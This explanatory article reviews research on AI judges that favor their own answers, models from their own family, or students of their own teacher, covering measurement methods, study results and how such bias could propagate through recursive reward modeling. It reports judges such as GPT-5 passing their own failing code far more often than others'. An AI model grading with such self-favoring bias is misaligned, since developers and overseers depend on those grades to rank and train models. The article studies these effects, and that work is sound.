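# Model-family favoritism and preference leakage in AI judges

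## AI judges, distilled students and recursive reward modeling

Developers and researchers now routinely use language models as judges, which score or compare the answers of other language models. These grades determine leaderboard rankings and guide the training of new models. Family favoritism is a judge's tendency to grade answers from other models in its own family higher than their quality warrants. Preference leakage is a related effect in which the judge overrates a model that learned from it or from a related model.

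In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Mistral-7B, an open model, one on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other on answers written by Google's Gemini 1.5. Both copies then answered the 805 open-ended instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test, and a judge picked the better answer to each. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 55.1% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but 36.8% when Gemini 1.5 was.

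Each judge preferred the copy trained on its own answers. The two percentages are not enough to tell which judge is more accurate. The GPT-taught copy may be slightly better and Gemini underrates it, or it may be worse and GPT-4o overrates it, or both judges may be biased. With only one pair of judges, their preferences could even differ for reasons unrelated to which model trained which copy.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

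A judge is usually an ordinary chat model that is given a question, one or more answers and written instructions on what to look for. It returns a verdict, often with reasons. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They studied it because human ratings are slow and expensive, and nobody can write a fixed program that grades open-ended answers.

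In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. To collect preferences, Li and colleagues instructed the judge to solve the question itself first, then compare both answers with its own, ignoring their order, their length and the assistants' names. Comparing the answers with its own could lead the judge to favor one that resembles it. Because many judges favor whichever answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only when the same answer wins both times.

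Alternatively, a judge can give a single answer a numeric score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for scoring helpfulness, accuracy and clarity with a whole number from 1 to 10. Scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many models to rank, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Twenty models make 190 pairs per question but need only twenty scores. However, according to Zheng and colleagues, single scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more when the judge changes.

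Either format can include a rubric, which breaks overall quality into narrower criteria that the judge checks separately. For mathematics and other questions with a known solution, the evaluator can also give the judge a reference answer.

### Teachers, students and reward models

In distillation, a student model trains on data generated by a teacher model. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers and two copies of Mistral-7B as students. They drew 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had each teacher answer them. They then trained one student on each teacher's answers, so that it learned to predict the text piece by piece. They started from the pretrained version of Mistral-7B because the chat version might already have learned from another model's writing.

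A student trained this way learns only from the teacher's text and has no access to its weights, but it can still pick up the teacher's tone, layout and recurring phrases along with the content.

A model family is a developer's line of models that share an architecture, training data or a common ancestor, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Training on a teacher model's outputs does not make a model part of the teacher's family. Mistral-7B trained on GPT-4o's answers is still not a GPT model, because its architecture and pretraining come from Mistral. A model's family is usually clear from its name, but its teachers are often unknown because most developers do not disclose their training data.

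A judge's verdicts can also be used in training, usually through a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers are preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

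The fitting step commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include the reason an answer won, so a reward model fits whatever separates winners from losers in its data, whether accuracy or a stylistic habit.

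An AI judge can replace people in choosing the preferred answer, or its grade can serve directly as the reward. In one baseline of *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a judge rates each answer on a fixed scale, and a linear rule converts the rating into a reward.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined several of these roles in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to score answers from 0 to 9 and trained Qwen3 models of various sizes to reproduce the scores. These smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three other models, one each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 lines, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results. The team considered using Qwen3 in place of gpt-oss-120b but decided against it "to prevent bias", since the smaller judges were Qwen3 models. However,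 those judges still supplied the rewards for training a Qwen3 model.

Reward models also belong to model families, because they are typically small networks on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The distinction between judges and reward models is not sharp, and Liu and colleagues use one word for both. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes them by the source of their criteria. A prompted judge gets its criteria from its instructions, whereas a reward model learns them from its training data and usually gives no written explanation. Favoritism in a reward model would therefore leave less evidence to inspect.

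### Self-preference, family favoritism and preference leakage

Two facts separate the effects in the table below: who wrote the answer, and how that writer is related to the judge.

| Effect | Writer of the answer | Example with GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The judge itself | GPT-4o grades its own answer |
| Family favoritism | Another model of the judge's family | GPT-4o grades an answer by GPT-4 Turbo |
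| Preference leakage | A student whose teacher is the judge or a relative of the judge | GPT-4o grades Mistral-7B after it trained on GPT-4o's answers |

Self-preference has the longest history and the most names. Zheng and colleagues borrowed "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology, and others write "egocentric bias" or "self-bias". *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) calls family favoritism "family-conditioned preference". To keep out related effects, the study has no judge grade its own answers and compares finished models without training new ones. For preference leakage, Li and colleagues count a teacher as related to the judge if the two are the same model, one descends from the other, or they belong to the same family.

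The effects can occur together. If a Qwen model learns from a larger Qwen model and a third Qwen model grades it, an inflated score could come from the family tie, the teaching, or both, and it would be impossible to tell which from the score alone. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by choosing students from the Mistral and Qwen families and judges from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

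### Recursive reward modeling

Relatedness may matter more when the grading of one model is used to train the next than in the single round of grading discussed so far. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written mostly at DeepMind, is the best-known proposal for such a chain. It starts from the problem that people can only grade work they can assess. Some work is too technical for them, such as machine code, or too large, such as a corporate network, or has delayed effects, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

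Their answer is to let trained models help people evaluate the next one:

1. People give feedback on the behavior of an agent A1, on a task that they can assess alone. A reward model learns from the feedback, and A1 trains on the reward model's scores.
2. People assess the work of a second agent, A2, on a harder task, and A1 assists them. Their feedback trains a reward model for A2, and A2 trains on its scores.
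3. A2 assists in the assessment of A3, and so on. At step k, agent A(k−1) helps people evaluate agent Ak.

Helpers can find background information, summarize large amounts of material, interpret the inner workings of Ak, or solve a smaller problem that the person has split off. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to produce a training signal would take people a lot of time, so helpers summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing the book, and people can train the helpers with ordinary feedback.

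The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production, at least for many tasks. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for some, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it, but they argue that evaluation is again easier than production if the user also asks for an explanation. They compare the scheme to a company in which managers assess their staff with help from other teams and are in turn assessed, up to the chief executive. The human user has a say at every level, but does less of the evaluation and relies more on the agents as k grows.

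They leave open whether errors accumulate. A mistake by A(k−1) might cause a larger one in the training of Ak, or the setup might dampen it, for instance by using several helpers or by training agents to find mistakes. They suggest that if the errors stay within bounds, one could argue by induction, as in proofs about the natural numbers, that the whole chain is aligned, with each agent's alignment supporting the next one's.

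The agents in recursive reward modeling can be closely related, and according to Leike and colleagues they "may share model parameters or even be copies of the same agent". A developer with one strong model has an obvious reason to use it at every level. *RLVP* (2026) already tests a single-level version, in which the model being trained also acts as its own critic.

All three effects could arise in this chain, though this is an inference from the procedure. If A1 and A2 are copies, A1 helps assess text it could have written, which invites self-preference. If they are different models from the same family, family favoritism is possible. If A2 also learned from text that A1 wrote, preference leakage is possible too. In the original proposal, a person still gives the verdict, so any favoritism could affect it only through what A1 points out or leaves out. If an AI judge replaces the person,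 its favoritism would affect the reward directly.

### What has to be true for kinship to matter

A judge may give related models high marks because they write good answers, so having related models at neighboring levels is not in itself a problem. Under Awuni and colleagues' test, changing the judge should not systematically change which answer wins, once ordinary differences in quality are accounted for.

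Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, put the same idea into a formula. Leaving out some constants, it reads

judge's score = d + b × quality + g (if the judge wrote the answer) + f (if another model of its family did) + random error.

Quality is a grade from an independent source, such as trained human raters. In the model, d is how lenient the judge is toward all models, b is how closely its scores follow quality, g is self-preference and f is family favoritism. In the paper's example, b is 0.8, g is 0.25 and d is zero, and two answers each have a quality of 0.5. The judge gives an unrelated model's answer 0.4 and its own answer 0.65.

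A generous judge has a large d, which raises every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. Random error can flip individual verdicts but doesn't favor any model in the long run. Kinship becomes a problem when g or f differs from zero, because answers of equal quality can then get different scores depending on how their authors are related to the judge. The formula has no term for a model's teacher, so a Mistral model that learned from GPT-4o counts as unrelated to GPT-4o. Capturing preference leakage would require another term.

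None of these terms requires the judge to recognize a related model. If a judge gives higher scores to bulleted lists and its family writes many of them, f is positive as long as the independent raters don't also favor lists. If they do, the formula counts the higher scores as quality.

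## How family favoritism is separated from quality, and how large it is

A judge may usually pick its own family's answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises this objection to early tests of self-preference. A test that only counts wins would label a model biased for always preferring its own answers to a much weaker rival's, even if its answers deserved to win. To measure favoritism, researchers need to compare the judge's verdict with a reference, such as a known correct answer, a human grade, or an unrelated judge's verdict on the same text.

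### Questions with a known answer

Quality is easiest to establish when a program can check the answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used such tasks in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*: math problems, multiple-choice factual questions, and short programming exercises with test cases. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The team measured bias on items where exactly one of the two answers was correct, so every verdict for the judge's own answer was either right or wrong.

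Most of the self-preference was deserved. When the largest Qwen judge picked its own answer to a math problem, that answer was correct almost 97% of the time. Judges that solved more problems also graded more accurately and picked their own answers more often, so a high rate of self-preference was mostly a sign of a capable model.

But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, the same Qwen judge still preferred its own answer in 86% of the math comparisons and 73% of the factual ones. Both findings can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's answer is correct on 95 of 100 items, the rival's is correct on the other five, and the judge picks its own answer on all 95 and on four of the five. Its answer is then correct in 96% of the cases where it picks it, but it also picks its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is wrong.

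Some of that 86% may not be favoritism. A model that makes a mistake often lacks the knowledge to spot it, and might accept the same wrong answer from another model. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before the verdict. This fits this explanation, since more reasoning helps a judge find errors in any model's answer. Showing favoritism would also require measuring how often the judge chooses other models' wrong answers. The experiment doesn't test family favoritism, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own.

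*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) separates favoritism from quality by comparing judges' grades with verified results. Twelve models from five families graded one another's answers against yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. For each judge and each writer, the paper calculates how often the judge passed a criterion that the answer had failed. It then divides the judge's rate for other models in its family by its rate for unrelated models. A judge that is equally lenient toward both groups gets a ratio of 1. A ratio of 1.5 means that the judge overlooks failures 50% more often when the answer comes from another model in its family.

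When the same ratio is calculated for each judge's own answers, most of the ratios on the coding test are clearly above 1. On the instruction-following test, eleven of twelve are above 1, but only two by more than chance could easily explain. The ratios for siblings follow a similar pattern. Clear criteria therefore do not remove the bias, at least in coding.

A modest number of errors can produce the largest ratios. GPT-5 passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as unrelated models' failing code, but it graded 97% of all criteria correctly, so it almost never passed the unrelated models' failing code. Strong models may also fail in subtler ways that any judge would find hard to catch. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the coding answers by how often all twelve judges graded them correctly and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and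 15 in the three harder groups. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, and neither value differs reliably from 1. Difficulty therefore explains some of the apparent bias, but much less of it for GPT-5 than for gpt-oss-120b.

### Comparing judges on the same answers

For open-ended questions, researchers can keep the answers fixed and change the judge. Awuni and colleagues did this with four open-weight model families from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5), using 194 open-ended prompts from three public tests. For each prompt, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, once in each order. Four families make six pairs, so the experiment produced 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts.

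A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The team averaged the two orders, so if a judge changed its mind when the order changed, each answer received 0.5. Let P(j, c) be the average result that judge family j gives to candidate family c. It has four parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + γ(j, c)

Here μ is the overall average, a(j) is how generously judge j scores overall, b(c) is the general strength of candidate family c, and γ(j, c) is the extra that judge j gives candidate c in particular. Favoritism is γ(f, f), the extra that family f's judge gives to family f. The b terms add up to zero across the four families, and the γ terms add up to zero for each judge and for each candidate. Each comparison awards exactly one point, so each judge's four averages add up to 2. Therefore μ is 0.5 and a(j) is zero for every judge.

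The obvious way to look for favoritism is to take one judge and subtract the average result that it gives to the other three families from the result that it gives to its own. This naive gap works out as

4/3 × (b(f) + γ(f, f)).

The factor 4/3 appears because the other three values must offset the first, so they average minus one third of it. The family's real strength, b(f), also affects the result, so a strong family makes its judge look biased even if the judge is fair, and a weak family can hide its judge's bias.

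Awuni and colleagues instead take one candidate family and compare judges. They subtract the average result that the other three judges give to family f from the result that family f's own judge gives it. The strength b(f) is the same under every judge, so it cancels, and what remains is

4/3 × γ(f, f).

Qwen and Yi have very different naive gaps but the same corrected lift. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 0.620. Since that judge's four averages add up to 2, it gave the other families 0.460 on average, for a naive gap of 0.160. But the other judges also rated Qwen highly, at 0.544, so its corrected lift is only 0.076. Yi's judge gave Yi 0.497 and the other families 0.501 on average, for a naive gap of −0.004, which suggests no favoritism. But the other judges gave Yi only 0.421, so its corrected lift is also 0.076.

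| Family | Result from its own judge | Average from the other judges | Naive gap | Corrected lift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |

The naive gaps correlate strongly with the families' strength (0.95). The corrected lifts do not correlate strongly with strength, and all four are positive. On average, a family did 6.7 percentage points better under its own judge than under the other judges, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4 points. The naive gaps have the same average because the families' strengths cancel out across a balanced panel. The naive method therefore gets the overall effect right but assigns it to the wrong families, which would seriously mislead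 anyone trying to decide which judge to distrust.

The 6.7 points are slightly more than a single judge adds. Judges gave their own families 55.1% on average, where a panel of fair judges would average 50%, so a family judge turns an even contest into one of roughly 55 to 45. The remaining 1.7 points come from the other judges, each of which favors a rival in one of the family's three pairings. For comparison, Awuni and colleagues found that the typical gap between neighbors among the top ten models on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard was 1.1 points, and only one of the nine gaps was larger than 6.7. Leaderboard win rates are a different quantity, so this does not mean that changing the judge would reorder that list.

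### How stable the estimate is

In this experiment, swapping the order of the two answers changed the judges' choice in 55.4% of cases overall and in 78.8% of cases for Gemma's judge. Random variation alone can't explain Gemma's rate. A judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, independently of the order, contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. Gemma's judge must have been responding to position, and Awuni and colleagues estimate that it picked the first answer about 88% of the time.

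Contradictory pairs count as ties, so they add nothing to the measured favoritism. This keeps position effects out of the estimate, but it also discards any family preference in those pairs. Among the pairs where the judge picked the same winner both times, the lift was 21.1 points, about three times the main figure of 6.7. That isn't a better estimate, because judges may be most consistent where their preferences are strongest, and far more of these pairs came from Qwen's judge than from Gemma's. Still, it suggests that 6.7 points could be too low for a judge less affected by order.

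Other choices also changed the size of the effect, but never its direction. Across 72 combinations of tie rules, prompt sources and judge sizes, the lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. It was 3.9 points on prompts from WildBench, a collection of real user requests, and 7.7 on the other two sources. Removing Qwen's judge lowered it to 3.7 points, while removing any other judge left it between 7.1 and 9.1. A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision, on about a third of the prompts, gave 6.6 points. The separate lifts for Qwen and Llama were still positive in that rerun, but no longer clearly different from zero.

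The lift may also partly reflect self-preference rather than family favoritism. Awuni and colleagues state that no judge scored its own answers. However, each family had a large and a small model, judges of both sizes graded the same answers, and the paper does not specify which size wrote them. If one size wrote them all, either the large or the small judges were grading their own work. The lift was 6.7 points with the large judges and 4.6 with the small ones, so it would still be positive for whichever group did not grade its own work.

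### People as the outside measure

Comparing judges on the same answers shows that they disagree, but not which of them is right. Gemma's answers might have real merits that Gemma's judge detects and the other three miss. As an independent check, Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They excluded one researcher whose labels looked careless under criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of these had verdicts from all four judges.

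On these pairs, belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's odds of support by about 45%. Controlling for the human label changed the figure to about 47%, so human-rated quality did not explain the effect. This is weaker support than it appears, because the design nearly guarantees it. Every judge saw every pair, so each pair includes a verdict from the better answer's family and another from the worse answer's family. Quality and family ties are therefore unrelated in these data, and controlling for quality could hardly have reduced the effect. A more revealing test would check whether a judge's extra support for its family goes mainly to answers that people also prefer.

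The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues relies more on human grades, which supply its quality term. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and each model also graded all the answers for qualities such as completeness, helpfulness and factual correctness. Three trained raters graded every answer on the same scales.

GPT and Claude judges gave other models in their own families higher scores than the human grades justified, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-preference of the more biased judges was around 0.02. Average scores ran from about 0.90 to 1.0, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart, so even a bias this small can decide which of them ranks first. The analysis used 90% intervals, which make it somewhat easier for an effect to count as significant than the usual 95%.

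Noise in the human grades weakens this method. If raters miss part of an answer's quality and the judge gives credit for it, the regression can count that credit as bias. The raters gave identical scores 81% of the time, but mainly because most answers got high marks. Their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Missed quality would make strong families look biased, and the strongest models in the set were GPT and Claude models, while the two weakest came from Llama and Mistral.

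Several results make this explanation less likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of older Claude models, although they had no advantage in quality. The family effect remained when the team removed the weakest models, and when they replaced the human grades with grades from judges in an uninvolved family. Controlling for answer length made almost no difference. The contrast between the families is probably real, although all the answers and grades date from November 2024.

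### Siblings and the judge's own answers

The evidence for newer models comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, then ranked the full set of answers without seeing which model wrote each one. For each answer, the team compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Like Awuni and colleagues' corrected comparison, this varies the judge while keeping the answer the same.

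Every judge favored itself. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the others placed it, on a list of eight. A selection of the judges shows how misleading other measures can be:

| Judge | Advantage in rank for its own answer | Difference in score (0–5 scale) | Share of rivals ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
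| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but most other judges also ranked it first, and its advantage in rank was below average. The Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers near the top, but still ranked them higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, but ranked them more than two positions higher. This is possible if Terra grades all answers strictly, but its own less strictly.

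The judges favored their own answers even when the writers' names were hidden. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of the questions with every writer's name visible, the average advantage fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Removing the grading criteria also made little difference. In a second experiment, the models played the doctor in conversations with a simulated patient, and the advantage was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

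Family favoritism is harder to measure in this study. Judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, but that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, and Ansari and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects. With two models per family, half of the rankings in the average are judges' rankings of their own answers. If judges gave the other model in their family no advantage, the family figure should be roughly 0.61, half of the 1.22-position advantage they gave their own answers. It is about twice that, which suggests that the other model also gained roughly one position, assuming all the rankings count equally. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete when the paper appeared, so the comparison relies entirely on other models' rankings.

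A judge that strongly favors itself evidently does not always favor its siblings. Pombal and colleagues measured how far each judge overrated or underrated each model on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, after subtracting the judge's general leniency. Because the criteria include matters of judgment, such as tone, they used a majority vote of five judges, one from each family, in place of a correct answer. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 but underrated its sibling gpt-oss-120b by 1.5 points, close to the average among unrelated judges.

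The smallest Gemma judge, with 4 billion parameters, overrated itself by 10.9 points and the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8, while judges from other families underrated those two models by about a point on average. The two larger Gemma judges overrated the smallest Gemma model by 3.1 and 4.4 points, but both Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges overrated it by similar amounts, from 3.2 to 4.9 points. The larger Gemma judges also slightly underrated each other. On this test, family favoritism is clear only in the smallest Gemma judge, the least accurate of the three, although Pombal and colleagues describe a general tendency of Gemma judges to overrate Gemma models.

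Pombal and colleagues expect their figures for favoritism to be too low because each model family had a vote in the majority used as the standard. A bias that affects the vote becomes part of the standard, which may hide some favoritism.

### A study that found no favoritism

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for family favoritism and did not find it. They describe a procedure for choosing a judge before experts grade anything, which they tried on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, on the same coaching examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. Both models then responded to 200 new scenarios, and five judges scored the responses on seven measures, including correctness, safety and whether the coach invented facts.

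The family test used three of the judges: a larger Qwen model, a larger Granite model, and a Gemma model, which was unrelated to either student and served as a neutral control. For each judge, the team subtracted the Granite student's average score from the Qwen student's. If the Qwen and Granite judges favored their own families, this difference should be higher under the Qwen judge than under the Gemma judge, and lower under the Granite judge. Comparing each judge with the control removes the students' real difference in quality, much as changing the judge does in the other studies.

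Five of the fourteen comparisons (two judges on seven measures) pointed toward favoritism, but none of those five was statistically distinguishable from zero. The only clear difference was in the opposite direction, with the Qwen judge scoring the Qwen student 0.05 lower on correctness than the Gemma judge did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The study also checked whether a Claude judge favored the students because they had learned from Claude's writing. Each student had three versions, trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples. If the judge favored Claude's style, its scores for both students should have risen relative to a GPT judge's as the number of examples grew. This happened on none of the seven measures. On correctness, for example, the Claude judge became relatively more generous to the Qwen student but less generous to the Granite student.

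These results do not rule out a small bias. The comparison of correctness scores under the Qwen and Gemma judges has a margin of error of about ±0.035, so it could easily miss an effect of 0.02, like the self-preference that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found. Many scores were also close to the maximum. The Gemma and Granite judges each gave full marks for correctness more than 80% of the time, which leaves little room for favoritism to raise a score. DeShong and colleagues treat the result as a failure to detect bias rather than evidence that the judges are fair, and no dental expert had graded the responses.

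### Sample size, task or judge

Sample size can explain part of the disagreement between these studies, since 200 responses per student model are few for an effect this small. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, GPT and Claude judges favored other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Sample size cannot explain this difference, because all the judges graded the same 5,364 answers.

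The task and the grading format have more influence. Pombal and colleagues ran several formats on the same instruction-following test and found much stronger self-preference when a judge compared two answers directly than when it scored one answer at a time. This might help explain why favoritism appears in Awuni and colleagues' paired comparisons but not in the dental study, where judges saw single responses. The subject of the question seems to matter less. In the medical study, the average advantage that judges gave themselves ranged from 0.91 positions in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, a spread that chance could produce. The advantage varied more between judges, from 0.32 to 2.94 positions.

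The choice of judge is therefore the best-supported explanation. Results for Llama models in three separate studies support it. Llama 3.1 had the smallest lift of Awuni and colleagues' four families, Llama 3 judges showed no family bias when compared with human grades, and Llama 4 judges showed none on HealthBench. However, the Llama 4 judges overlooked failures in their own code 17% and 34% more often than in unrelated models' code. The Qwen judge in the dental study, Qwen3.8-27B, had the weakest self-preference of all eight judges in the medical study, so a different judge might have given the dental study a different result.

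Unlike the other models, both dental students had trained on thousands of Claude's responses, so they may have written more like Claude than like Qwen or Granite. If judges respond to the text itself rather than to where a model came from, this training could have removed whatever a related judge would have favored. DeShong and colleagues did not test the students before training, so their data cannot show whether it did.

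## Preference leakage: when the judge is related to the student's teacher

Li and colleagues define preference leakage by comparing how two judges score the same student. Let G be the teacher, S a student that learned from G's answers, and y an answer that S gives. One judge, J, is related to G, and another, J′, is not. If s(J, y) is the score that J gives to y, and E is the average over all the questions, leakage occurs when

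E[s(J, y)] > E[s(J′, y)].

The definition assumes that J′ is as skilled as J and differs only in having no tie to G. Otherwise, J could give higher scores because it is more lenient or because it detects strengths that J′ misses. Real judges never match this closely, so an experiment can only approximate the comparison.

J and G can be related in three ways:

| Tie | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
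| Same model | J = G | GPT-4o grades a student of GPT-4o |
| Inheritance | J derives from G, or G derives from J | GPT-4o grades a student whose teacher had learned from GPT-4o |
| Same family | J ∈ F and G ∈ F, where F is a model family | GPT-4 Turbo grades a student of GPT-4o |

The teacher may have learned from the judge, or the judge from the teacher. Li and colleagues tested only the first case and found almost as much leakage as when the same model filled both roles. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) covers the second case, describing small judges that learned to grade from a stronger model's evaluations and came to favor that model's answers. This is indirect evidence for leakage, because the favored answers came from the stronger model itself and not from one of its students.

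Preference leakage depends on the judge's relation to the student's teacher, whatever family the student belongs to. This is easy to overlook when choosing a judge. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on custom tasks, cites Li and colleagues' paper as a reason to exclude judges from the same vendor as the model under test. That rule prevents family favoritism, but it would still allow GPT-4o to grade a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o.

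### The main experiment

The two Mistral-7B students that learned from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were part of a larger experiment. Li and colleagues also used a third teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, with the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They added Qwen 2.5 14B as a second student model, again in its pretrained version, and trained three versions of each student model, one per teacher.

The team paired the versions of each student model and had all three teachers judge every pair. Both students in a pair started from the same model and trained on the same prompts, so they differed mainly in which teacher had written their training answers. The students answered the questions in AlpacaEval 2.0 and in Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult English questions. With two student models, three pairs for each, three judges and two tests, this produced 36 sets of verdicts.

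### How the preference leakage score works

The preference leakage score (PLS) summarizes how far two judges diverge, each toward its own student. Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that judge i awards to the student of teacher j. For each student, take the average of the win rates from the two judges:

A(i) = (W(i, i) + W(j, i)) / 2

The score is the average relative amount by which each judge exceeds this figure for its own student:

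PLS = ½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)]

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval 2.0, the calculation runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1%, and Gemini gave that student 36.8%. The average is 45.95%.
2. GPT-4o was 9.15 points above the average, which is 19.9% of 45.95.
3. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%. The average is 54.05%.
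4. Gemini was also 9.15 points above the average, which is 16.9% of 54.05.
5. The mean of 19.9% and 16.9% is 18.4%.

Both numerators are 9.15 because AlpacaEval 2.0 has no ties. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of g and Gemini gives that same student h, the first numerator is g − (g + h)/2 = (g − h)/2. The Gemini-taught student wins whenever the GPT-taught student loses, so its win rates are 1 − h from Gemini and 1 − g from GPT-4o. The second numerator is therefore (1 − h) − (2 − g − h)/2, which also equals (g − h)/2.

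With m = (g + h)/2, the whole score reduces to

PLS = (g − h) / (4m(1 − m)).

When the students are evenly matched, m is close to ½ and the denominator is close to 1, so the score is nearly equal to the gap between the judges. In this example, the gap is 18.3 points and the score is 18.4%.

The PLS therefore measures disagreement between the judges. It doesn't estimate how often the GPT-taught student should have won, so we can't tell from the 18.4% score whether the bias lies with GPT-4o, Gemini or both.

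A single positive score is weak evidence of leakage, because two judges with arbitrary preferences would each favor their own student about as often as the other's. Positive scores across many pairs of judges would be stronger evidence.

The denominator also raises the score when a contest is lopsided. When the Llama-taught Mistral student faced the Gemini-taught one, the Llama judge gave it a win rate of 39.5% and the Gemini judge gave it 22.6%. That 16.9-point gap is smaller than the 18.3-point gap for GPT-4o and Gemini, but the published score is higher, at 19.8%.

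### Ties inflate the Arena-Hard scores

Arena-Hard allows ties, and the published scores count ties as wins for neither student. This lowers both students' average win rates, which the score divides by, so the same disagreement between judges produces a higher score. GPT-4o gave its Mistral student 38.4% wins and 34.6% ties against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 18.2% wins and 39.8% ties. If each tie counts as half a win, as in Awuni and colleagues' study, that student's win rates become 55.7% and 38.1%, and the score drops from the published 28.7% to 17.7%.

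The last column of the table applies the same correction to every pair, using the published shares of wins, ties and losses.

| Student model | Teachers, also the judges | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, as published | Arena-Hard, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 18.4% | 28.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.4% | −1.5% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 19.8% | 13.1% | 5.9% |
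| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 18.6% | 37.1% | 25.6% |
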